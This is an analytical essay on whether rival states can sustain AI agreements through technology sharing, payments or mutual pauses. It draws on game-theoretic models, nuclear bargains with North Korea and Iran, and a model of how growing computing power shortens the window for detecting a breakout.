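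The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets almost as much new knowledge as its own research would have produced, without paying for that research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology. With these numbers, the leader has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI in each period, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average.

Once the leader makes the final discovery, which it does not share, the laggard loses 4 per period without compensation. The laggard accepts the deal because it would probably have lost the race anyway, and until then it does better under the deal than it would by racing.

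### Why the gap matters

In the model, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any payment if ordinary discoveries are worth little. In the main example, they are worth too much for that. A period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1, plus 0.25 in expected accidents, and brings a 40% chance of a discovery worth 0.45 per period forever. That chance is worth about 3.4 today, so the laggard would keep doing research even with no hope of winning the race, and only a deal can stop it.

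Stafford and Trager find that a deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard's chances of winning a race, which can be calculated from the values in their example, help explain why.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Deal |
| 2 | 24% | Deal | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | Deal | Race |
| 4 | 12% | Deal | Race |

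At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Withholding one discovery lets it keep an extra 0.45 per period, worth 9 today, but risks losing the race. The difference between winning and losing is 5 per period, worth 100 today. If the risk of losing is small enough, the leader does better by taking the certain 9, even after counting the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap can be neither too small nor too large.

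Lowering the stakes prevents a deal. If the loser loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard has less to fear from losing and would accept a deal whatever the gap. But the leader now gains only 40 by winning rather than losing, so it refuses to share whatever the gap. Higher stakes make the leader more afraid of a race, so it will keep sharing when the laggard is further behind.

This result depends on the other values in Stafford and Trager's calculations. It appears when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be transformative, and the benefit of ordinary discoveries falls in a middle range. If that benefit is too high, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows a deal. If accidents do enough harm relative to that benefit, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, because even a laggard with no chance of winning can cause an accident that hurts both.

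### Why cash can fail where technology works

The leader could instead pay the laggard in money. The laggard would stop doing research but would not learn anything, so the gap would widen with each of the leader's discoveries. If the gap started at two, the laggard's chance of winning a race would fall from 24% to 8% after three discoveries, and to less than 3% after six. As that chance falls, the leader is willing to pay less.

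In some versions of the model, a laggard that is far enough behind would give up even without payment, so the leader can stop paying. This makes the last payment before that point a problem. Suppose that breaking out is worth 100 to the recipient this year or next year, and nothing after that. By the earlier formula, the smallest benefits needed are 10 this year and 100 next year. If the provider pays the 100 at the start of next year, the recipient can take the money and break out anyway. If the provider waits until the end of that year, the threat is gone and it has no reason to pay. The recipient therefore breaks out next year. The provider can foresee this, so it has little reason to pay even the 10 this year, and the deal never starts.

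Sharing older technology avoids this because the laggard remains a threat. After the leader has made ten discoveries, the gap is still two, the laggard still has a 24% chance of winning a race, and the leader has as much reason to share as it did at the start. Part of the leader's reward for complying is that it keeps its lead. The laggard also benefits by staying close enough that the leader still has reason to share with it.

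Cash can work if discoveries are rare, because the last stage before the payments stop may then last so long that the laggard is content to wait. With a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, that stage lasts two and a half periods on average, and with a 5% chance it lasts twenty. This agrees with Powell's finding that slow shifts in power do less damage than fast ones. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works. The advantage of technology over cash is clearest when ordinary AI improves quickly but transformative AI is still far away.

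Access to the provider's models over the internet probably works more like cash than like shared technology. Stafford and Trager mention it as another way to compensate the laggard, which could use a technology without learning how it works. The recipient's hospitals and companies would benefit, but its engineers would be no better able to build a frontier model if the provider cut them off. Many of the benefits a provider would be most comfortable offering have this weakness. Knowledge that keeps the threat credible may also help a recipient that has decided to cheat.

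A leader can also stop the gap from widening by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing AI companies. In one pattern of play, the leading company advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The follower never pauses while it is behind. Neither company pays the other, and the leader pauses because it fears an accident.

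### If the two sides cannot watch each other

So far we have assumed that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that does research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. If the research goes well, the laggard might reach transformative AI first, and if not, it is no further behind than before. But it cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing its research. An accident would also expose it and end the deal.

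For some parameter values, the laggard gains from secret research, so the leader expects it and refuses to share from the start. For others, the deal survives even though the leader cannot inspect the laggard. This happens when transformative AI is a long way off, or when accidents are likely or damaging. The laggard may then prefer to accept free technology and save the cost of research. In some cases it would do so even if secret research could never be detected, because its small chance of winning isn't worth the money.

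A provider can cheat too, by hiding discoveries to avoid sharing them. In a second extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has found, so the leader promises one piece of technology at fixed intervals instead of one for each discovery. Such a deal can also hold, but if the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or lying, so it ends the deal and goes back to research. Stafford and Trager think that hiding discoveries would bring the leader limited profit, since it could not sell products based on them, but this argument is weaker for AI that a company uses mainly for its own research.

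These results show that a deal can survive without inspection, but not that it usually would. Stafford and Trager marked the paper as a preliminary draft and found many of the results by computing examples. Their model has two states with the same discount factor, and neither can attack or sabotage the other. It treats knowledge as a series of equal units, but they do not try to say how a real agreement would measure one. They suggest the leader might hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule.

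For AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that research always proceeds at the same speed. In the model, a state that is two discoveries behind needs the same average time to make them whether it starts today or in ten years. If better AI speeds up the research of the state that has it, the leader's next two discoveries may take it a month, while the laggard would need years to match them. A gap of two discoveries would then be too wide for the deal. The agreement would have to narrow the gap over time to preserve the laggard's threat, and the leader would have good reason to refuse.

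The model also leaves out the choice between working quickly and working safely. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later added this choice and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. This finding strengthens the case for a deal when the stakes are high, but it doesn't make the provider's promise easier to believe.

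### A larger prize or a weaker threat

Progress in AI can therefore give a provider reason both to keep paying and to stop. The earlier breakout had a prize of 300, an even chance of success and a cost of 50. Suppose the provider would also lose 400 if the breakout succeeded. The table shows what happens if more capable AI doubles both the prize and the provider's loss.

| Situation | Recipient's breakout payoff | Provider's expected loss from an attempt |
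|---|---|---|
| At signing | 300 × 0.5 − 50 = 100 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Stakes double, chance stays at 50% | 600 × 0.5 − 50 = 250 | 800 × 0.5 = 400 |
| Stakes double, chance falls to 5% | 600 × 0.05 − 50 = −20 | 800 × 0.05 = 40 |

In the second row, the recipient needs benefits worth 250 instead of 100, but the provider is also willing to give more, up to 400. In the third row, AI is just as valuable, but the recipient would lose by attempting a breakout, so the provider can stop giving benefits without any consequence. Even with a forecast that AI will become twice as valuable, a recipient can't predict whether its benefits will grow or disappear unless it also knows whether it will still be able to break out.

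Whether the provider keeps paying may depend on what the recipient wants to build. If the recipient would be satisfied with older systems, its threat to build them could stay credible for a long time, but the provider would pay to prevent this only if those systems could still hurt it. If the recipient threatens to overtake the leader, that threat might stop being credible within a few years.

In the earlier example of a five-year boom, the promise of later benefits was enough to keep the recipient from attempting a breakout, even though it received nothing at first. That promise is credible only if a breakout is still possible in year five and beyond. If the recipient's chance of success has collapsed by then, it will have given up five years of chances to break out and received nothing in return.

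A mutual pause has the opposite problem, since the threat in Gan's model grows over time instead of fading.

The provider can also weaken the threat deliberately. Powell describes a state that must keep spending on arms to deter an enemy and may decide that a war to remove the enemy would be cheaper. In 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. The United States never started such a war. A provider paying 10 a year forever faces a milder form of the same choice. The payments are worth 100 today, so if it could end the recipient's programme for good by spending 60 on export controls or sabotage, it would save 40. A recipient would want the agreement to forbid this, but the provider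 would have the same reason to break that promise as to stop paying.

### What could make the promise believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise by the United States not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the survival of other countries. A promise to keep paying would be easier to keep, but a recipient could doubt it for the same reasons. Penalties for breaking it that seem large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. A government that intends to keep its promise may also be replaced by one that does not.

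Patell and Guest think reputation gives a provider only limited reason to keep paying, because a state with an overwhelming lead may not need the countries whose trust it would lose by stopping. American voters also might not punish their leaders for ending payments to a rival. Large early payments prove little about later ones, since a provider that plans to stop in five years would also pay now to keep the recipient quiet until then.

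Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the provider loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely for its own work. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the chips would stay useful to the United States. With an ordinary deposit, the provider could wait until it got its money back and then default.

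The deposit in escrow has to be large enough to matter to a provider that has become much richer, but small enough for the provider's legislature to approve. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the provider's economy. A provider with powerful AI might also take the chips back by force, though the host could try to destroy them first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today. They are more hopeful when the other side is uncertain whether a decisive lead is possible, or expects it to be temporary, because a weaker assurance may then be enough.

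The recipient could instead protect itself by keeping the ability to restart its AI programme. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that China could halt a frontier programme under an agreement without fully dismantling it, and resume if the United States broke its side of the deal. This would cost less than continuing research while preserving the threat. But if frontier AI keeps advancing, a halted programme becomes less useful every year, and the recipient would need new knowledge or hardware to preserve the same threat. Justen also warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power, and a provider that pays only those who could hurt it would encourage them to do so.

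Justen notes that benefits that are easy to withdraw, such as access to an AI model, need more credibility than money already paid. Such access can end quickly. In June 2026 the US government invoked export controls to stop any foreign national from using Anthropic's most capable class of models, including the consumer version, Froman reports in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government acted out of concern for safety, and no foreign state had given up an AI programme in return for the access it lost. But a state considering such a trade would have to allow for losing access in the same way, even if the company running the models wanted to keep serving it.

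The two sides might agree more easily before they know which of them will be ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China promise early on to share some of their later resources, while each still fears that the other could come to dominate. The agreement would insure each side against its own defeat. The winner would still be tempted to break its promise once it knew it had won, so the sketch relies on third parties and on AI tools that would let a state bind itself. Neither side could count on such tools today.

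## What do nuclear bargains show about paying a state whose programme advances?

Governments have some experience of offering another state benefits not to build something that would change the balance of power. Since the 1960s, the United States has offered countries such as Japan, North Korea and Iran territory, fuel or an end to sanctions if they did not build nuclear weapons. In these bargains, the United States is usually the provider, the state with the nuclear programme is the recipient, and breakout means building a bomb. A bomb takes years to build, so the breakout payoff rises as the programme gets closer to producing one. The provider has to decide when to make an offer as well as how much to offer.

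### Early deals and late deals

The political scientists Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. The state providing the benefits enforces an early deal by threatening sanctions and a late one by threatening immediate conflict. The late deal must give the recipient more despite the harsher threat, so a state that expects the late offer will refuse the early one and keep building.

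An earlier version of their model, a joint chapter in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), shows where the benefits come from. The recipient has to complete two stages to get a bomb, and the provider only sometimes sees what the recipient is doing. Only war destroys value in the model, so the joint surplus is the cost of the war the two sides avoid. If the provider would never fight, there is no surplus to share, and it would rather live with the bomb than pay enough to prevent it.

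Suppose that the two states divide 100 a year. A war would give the provider 80 if the recipient had no bomb yet, but only 40 if it did, and would cost each side 10 a year. The discount factor is 0.9. Once the provider knows that the recipient has reached the last stage, a deal has to meet two conditions. The provider must prefer war to waiting, or its threat is empty, and cheating must cost the recipient more than it gains. The most that the provider can take away is the 20 a year that the two sides save by not fighting, while a bomb would shift 40 a year to the recipient. So the second condition is

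chance of success or detection × 20 ≥ chance of success × 40.

| Yearly chance that the programme succeeds | Would the provider attack without a deal? | Yearly chance of detection that a deal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | No deal possible |
| 20% | Yes | 25% |
| 30% | Yes | 43% |
| 40% | Yes | 67% |
| More than 50% | Yes | No deal possible |

In this model, the provider does not fear the slowest programme enough to make a credible threat of war. With the fastest programme, the recipient is too tempted to cheat, even if inspectors would catch every attempt. Better monitoring always helps, but a less destructive war can help or hurt, because it makes the threat more credible while reducing the surplus from a deal.

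If the recipient breaks an early deal and its programme advances, both sides will prefer a new deal to a war. The recipient can foresee this, so it has less to fear from breaking the first deal. Coe's chapter suggests that some states might even start a programme mainly to collect a payment for stopping it. A provider that faces several such states may still choose to fight one of them to discourage the others from doing the same.

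An AI agreement that raised a recipient's benefits whenever its own programme advanced would create the same incentive to advance it. The incentive would be much weaker if benefits were tied to the worldwide value of AI, since one recipient has little influence over that value.

Bas and Coe found support for their predictions in the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes, but that record is short. In a 2012 chapter, they argued that outcomes depend heavily on chance, such as when a programme makes progress and when a rival finds out, which limits what anyone can infer from so few programmes. They also warned that many statistical studies make patterns look stronger than they are by counting each year of a programme as a separate case.

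Other evidence casts doubt on deals that rely on sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have been ineffective at halting weapons programmes already under way. It argues that their success is largely hidden because they deter states from starting programmes. Bell et al. (2023) also credit American sanctions policy with this deterrent effect. If so, a threat of sanctions may work best before there is any programme to bargain over.

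### Paying as long as the programme could restart

The political scientist Spaniel (2019) is more optimistic. In his model, a recipient that fears an attack, or that would find a bomb too expensive, does not build one, even without a reward. In the cases between these two, the provider immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the recipient accepts. Spaniel calls such deals "butter for bombs" agreements (*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, Duck of Minerva, 2012). They last because the recipient would start building if the concessions stopped.

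A simplified example shows why neither side wants to leave the bargain. Suppose that a bomb costs 100 to build and shifts 20 a year from the provider to the recipient, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 180 today, so building the bomb is worth a net 80. A benefit of 8 a year, starting this year, is worth the same amount, so it is enough to keep the recipient from building. If the provider stopped providing the benefit, the recipient would build, and the provider would save 80 but lose 180. If a bomb cost more than 180, the provider would not need to offer anything.

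Bargaining can fail if the state being paid expects to lose the ability to build a bomb, according to the abstract of Spaniel's talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI, 2016). This is Powell's commitment problem, which also explains why the leader in the technology-sharing model stops paying a laggard that has fallen too far behind.

In 2003, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in return for an end to sanctions and better relations. It had bought a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium but had since packed the machines into boxes. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes the programme as failing, so Libya had little to bargain with. Eight years after the deal, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have since cited his fate to justify their own weapons. The think tank CNAS (2019) argues that Washington has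 weakened its own offers by punishing adversaries even after they limited their programmes, and names Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

### A sweet spot in the middle

Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, examines when a state can gain the most from bargaining over its nuclear programme. A threat to build a bomb is not very credible until the state can produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon. In 1975, South Korea tried to bargain too early, when it had only contracts with France for a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. Washington threatened to put the whole security relationship in doubt, and Seoul had to cancel.

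Once a state can make fissile material, further progress strengthens its threat to build a bomb but makes its promise not to build one harder to believe. A state that could build a bomb quickly has to give up more equipment and accept more inspection to reassure others. People within the state also value the programme more as it matures, so giving it up gets harder. Volpe concludes that a state's leverage peaks at a "sweet spot", when it first becomes able to produce fissile material.

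This seems to contradict Bas and Coe, who find that the middle of a programme is a bad time for a deal, but part of the difference is in what counts as the middle. Producing fissile material is the hardest step, so rivals may believe that a state that has just done it is close to succeeding, in which case Bas and Coe would class the deal as late.

The two accounts also measure different things, since Bas and Coe look at how much the provider must offer, while Volpe looks at what the recipient gains after subtracting the sacrifices needed to make its promise convincing. Suppose a recipient can get benefits worth 200 now by making sacrifices worth 50, or benefits worth 260 in five years by making sacrifices worth 150. The later deal is more generous, as Bas and Coe predict, but the recipient's net gain falls from 150 to 110, as Volpe predicts. The accounts still disagree about whether the recipient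 has reason to wait, because it may gain by waiting in Bas and Coe's account but does better by settling now in Volpe's.

### North Korea, 1994–2002

North Korea had a reactor running at Yongbyon by 1986 and a large plant for extracting plutonium by 1991. In 1993 it offered to give up its weapons programme in return for political and material concessions. Volpe counts this as the "sweet spot" for bargaining. The offer also fits Bas and Coe's idea of a late deal, because North Korea faced the threat of an American attack.

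Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze these facilities and let inspectors monitor them. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two countries would also move towards normal relations. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling the frozen facilities until the new reactors were complete, so both sides left their largest concessions until last.

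The oil arrived, but often late. The United States did not ease most trade sanctions until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

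Lawrence writes in International Security that American analysts have often dismissed the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea as appeasement that was bound to fail, and that this judgement shaped later policy towards both North Korea and Iran. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the agreement restrained North Korea's nuclear ambitions for almost a decade, and that without it the country would almost certainly have a larger arsenal today. The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but it is unknown whether the promised reactors would have kept North Korea in the agreement, because they were never delivered.

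The later talks fit Volpe's account better than the idea that a state gains by waiting. North Korea made similar demands again, but by 2007 it had tested a bomb and was reluctant to disable its programme. A benefit that might have been enough in 1994 could no longer secure the same promise. Volpe argues that by then the programme's main purpose had become deterring an American attack.

### Iran, 2015–2026

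Iran received the main benefit of its nuclear deal about six months after agreeing to it, while North Korea had waited eight years for reactors that never came. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment and its heavy-water reactor programme and to accept closer monitoring. It had to cut its uranium stockpile by 98%, according to The Week's *Iran no longer bound by restrictions on nuclear programme* (2025). On January 16, 2016, the UN Security Council ended its earlier sanctions on Iran, which also got relief from American and European sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

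The full benefits lasted little more than two years. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and moved to reimpose US sanctions. Iran argued that the remaining parties were not doing enough to preserve the deal's benefits, and from July 2019 inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that by June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

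Spaniel's model correctly predicts that Iran would expand its programme after the benefits shrank. It has more trouble explaining why the United States stopped paying even though a restart was likely. Trump's government may have thought sanctions or force could contain the programme for less than the deal cost, or Trump may have valued the deal differently from the president who signed it.

The 2015 agreement also included a penalty, called snapback, which let any party force a Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it that August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned on September 27. The Congressional Research Service judges that the deal is effectively no longer in force.

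Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers. After an April ceasefire, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on June 17. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to build a bomb and agreed to dilute its enriched uranium at a minimum. The United States immediately licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21 and promised to "terminate all types of sanctions". The two governments left enrichment for a final deal and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate it.

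The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, though talks continued for a time. The August 17 deadline passed without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States. He asked it to meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence first. *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (Higashi, 2026) reports that mediators are still at work. The United States wants one comprehensive deal, while Iran wants a series of steps, as one would expect from a recipient that doubts it will ever receive the later rewards.

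The 2026 terms give Bas and Coe some support. Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, notes that the memorandum appears to lift American sanctions much more widely than the 2015 deal did. But Washington also wanted to end a war and reopen the strait, so the larger offer does not show how much an advanced nuclear programme was worth. It is also unclear how advanced the programme still is after two rounds of bombing.

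Volpe's account explains why the more generous offer has not produced a final deal. Iran's promise has become much harder to verify. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Inspectors could confirm a 98% cut in the stockpile in 2015, but they would now have to find the stockpile before they could confirm a cut.

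### Did civilian technology buy restraint?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers a similar bargain to most of the world. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

The nuclear powers have been slow to deliver the disarmament they promised. Sagan recalls that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen practical steps in 2000, including bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force early and preserving the treaty that limited missile defences. The test ban has still not entered into force, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. Nearly all members have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, which suggests that disarmament was not the benefit that kept them in it.

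Civilian technology may have done more, because it made recipients depend on their suppliers. Volpe notes that Japan's large reactor industry meant supplier states could impose harsh economic costs on Japan if it ever built a bomb. Bell et al. also list leverage over civilian energy programmes among the American policies that kept the spread of nuclear weapons slow.

The same technology also made breakout easier. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, according to The Journal's *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). India tested a nuclear device in 1974 after years of civilian assistance, and supplier countries then tightened their export controls. According to Volpe, Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, while Iran took seventeen under those tighter controls.

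Perhaps the benefits mattered less than pressure from the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman, whose work ISSF reviews, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other states from getting the bomb, partly to share the burden of enforcement. If they are right, many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a technology bargain they could not easily have refused, and the treaty's long survival is weak evidence that benefits alone can secure restraint. The Japanese case suggests that benefits work best when the recipient continues to need the supplier. An AI provider could maintain that dependence more easily by giving access to its models than by making a one-time gift of chips.

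### A prize that stayed the same size

In the nuclear models, the breakout payoff rises mostly because success gets closer, and the bomb does not become more valuable each year. Bas and Coe assume that it matters whether a state has nuclear weapons, but not how many. The earlier example of breakout had a prize of 300, an even chance of success and a cost of 50. If success becomes certain, the payoff rises from 100 to 250 and then stops rising. If instead the prize doubles three times while the chance stays even, the payoff reaches 1,150 and may keep rising.

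Nuclear negotiators could write a fixed benefit into a long agreement, such as North Korea's 500,000 tonnes of oil a year, without expecting the value of a bomb to outgrow it. The North Korean agreement failed for other reasons. With AI, the payoff from breakout could outgrow a fixed benefit, so an agreement on similar terms could fail even if both sides delivered everything on time, unless it provided for regular reviews of the benefits.

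Nuclear inspectors also have physical material to count, because a bomb needs a known minimum of uranium or plutonium. Few states have the plants to make either. The Stimson Center concludes from the cases of Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea that these advantages are not enough without intrusive inspection. In September 2026, more than a year after its last estimate, the IAEA could not establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

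Inspectors could also count AI chips, but a fixed limit on chips would restrain a recipient less each year, because training methods keep improving while the amount of uranium needed for a basic bomb stays about the same.

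## How long can a mutual pause hold while computing power grows?

A country that stops training better models can keep building data centres. Under most proposals for a mutual pause it would, because existing models need computing power to serve their users. If one side then breaks the pause, all that extra computing power becomes available for research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long two rivals would keep to a pause under these conditions. Gan's paper is partly a test of a proposal called Plan A.

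### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They raise the permitted level of AI together until about 2035, pause once AI systems surpass the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

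The two governments would not have to trust each other, because each would declare its chips, let the other's inspectors audit its data centres, and share control over where new chips go. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to. It also cites a co-author's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years.

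Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote Plan A, calls unused computing power "dry tinder". In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains that if the deal broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival, so if the deal broke down, each would destroy its own as it left, returning both to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

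Plan A also includes an asymmetric bargain, in which other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* describes this as more a nice gesture than a necessity, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. The rest of the plan depends on two rivals that can both break out.

### Why a frozen gap closes faster

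Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. As China closed the gap, it would have less left to copy and would have to rely on its own research.

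In a simplified version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and u is how much faster copying moves it forward than its own research does at the start. If u is 4 and δ is 0.134, the follower catches up in 12 months.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research becomes twice as fast each year. If the follower complies for a year and then breaks out, it starts from the same place but with faster research. This lowers u to 2 and the catch-up time to 8.2 months. After two years of compliance, u is 1 and the catch-up time is 5.2 months. The full simulation, in which research also speeds up during the breakout, gives catch-up times of 12 months for a breakout at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after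 one year and 5.74 months after two.

The response window, which is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, would have shrunk by more than half, even though an inspector comparing the two countries' best models would see the same six-month lead throughout. A rule requiring inspectors to discover cheating within a year would be adequate on the first day of the pause. But if the follower cheated in month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the deadline, and the follower would already have caught up.

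One solution is to hold breakout time constant instead of capability. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes that a pause should keep even a well-funded team at least two to three years away from dangerous AI, much as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran a year away from a bomb. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the most capable permitted models to restore the margin. The essay, written in September 2026, says the world should probably begin by destroying GPT-6 and Anthropic's leading models. Governments would find destroying models much harder to accept than a promise to stop where they are.

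### What each side will pay for monitoring

The leader could pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtook it. Some milder domestic rules backfire in Gan's simulations. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late in development and the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

Both countries would do better by pausing together, although each would be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for survival and up to 4 for strategic control over AI. The two share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

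| What a country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses (cooperation) | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances (breakout) | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances (race) | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses (waiting) | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values to illustrate the model, and there is no evidence of what values real governments would assign. With these payoffs and no monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each.

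Monitoring reduces the payoff from cheating because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. Its threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to it, while waiting is worth 0.6. If it restarts, the cheating country also gets 1.0, instead of 3.2.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of discoveries per month while a breakout is under way, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes undiscovered for the whole window is e^(−m × w). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

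e^(−m × w) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or equivalently m ≥ 0.383 / w.

The number 0.383 is ln(2.2 / 1.5), which measures how tempting breakout is compared with cooperation. A 12-month window requires an intensity of 0.0319. At that intensity, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and they would have the 32% chance mentioned earlier of discovering it in time.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times its intensity. Since each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, neither will accept an intensity above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Even that maximum would catch only about 49% of breakouts within a 12-month window. A 90% chance of discovery in that window would require an intensity of 0.192, more than three times what either country would accept.

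The two limits are equal when 0.383 / w = 0.0556, which gives a critical response window, w, of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

### When cooperation stops paying

The table shows what happens to an agreement for a 36-month pause if the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Each side's payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
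|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is barely worthwhile by month 18. The catch-up time exceeds the critical window at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Deterring a breakout in month 24 would still be technically possible, but too expensive.

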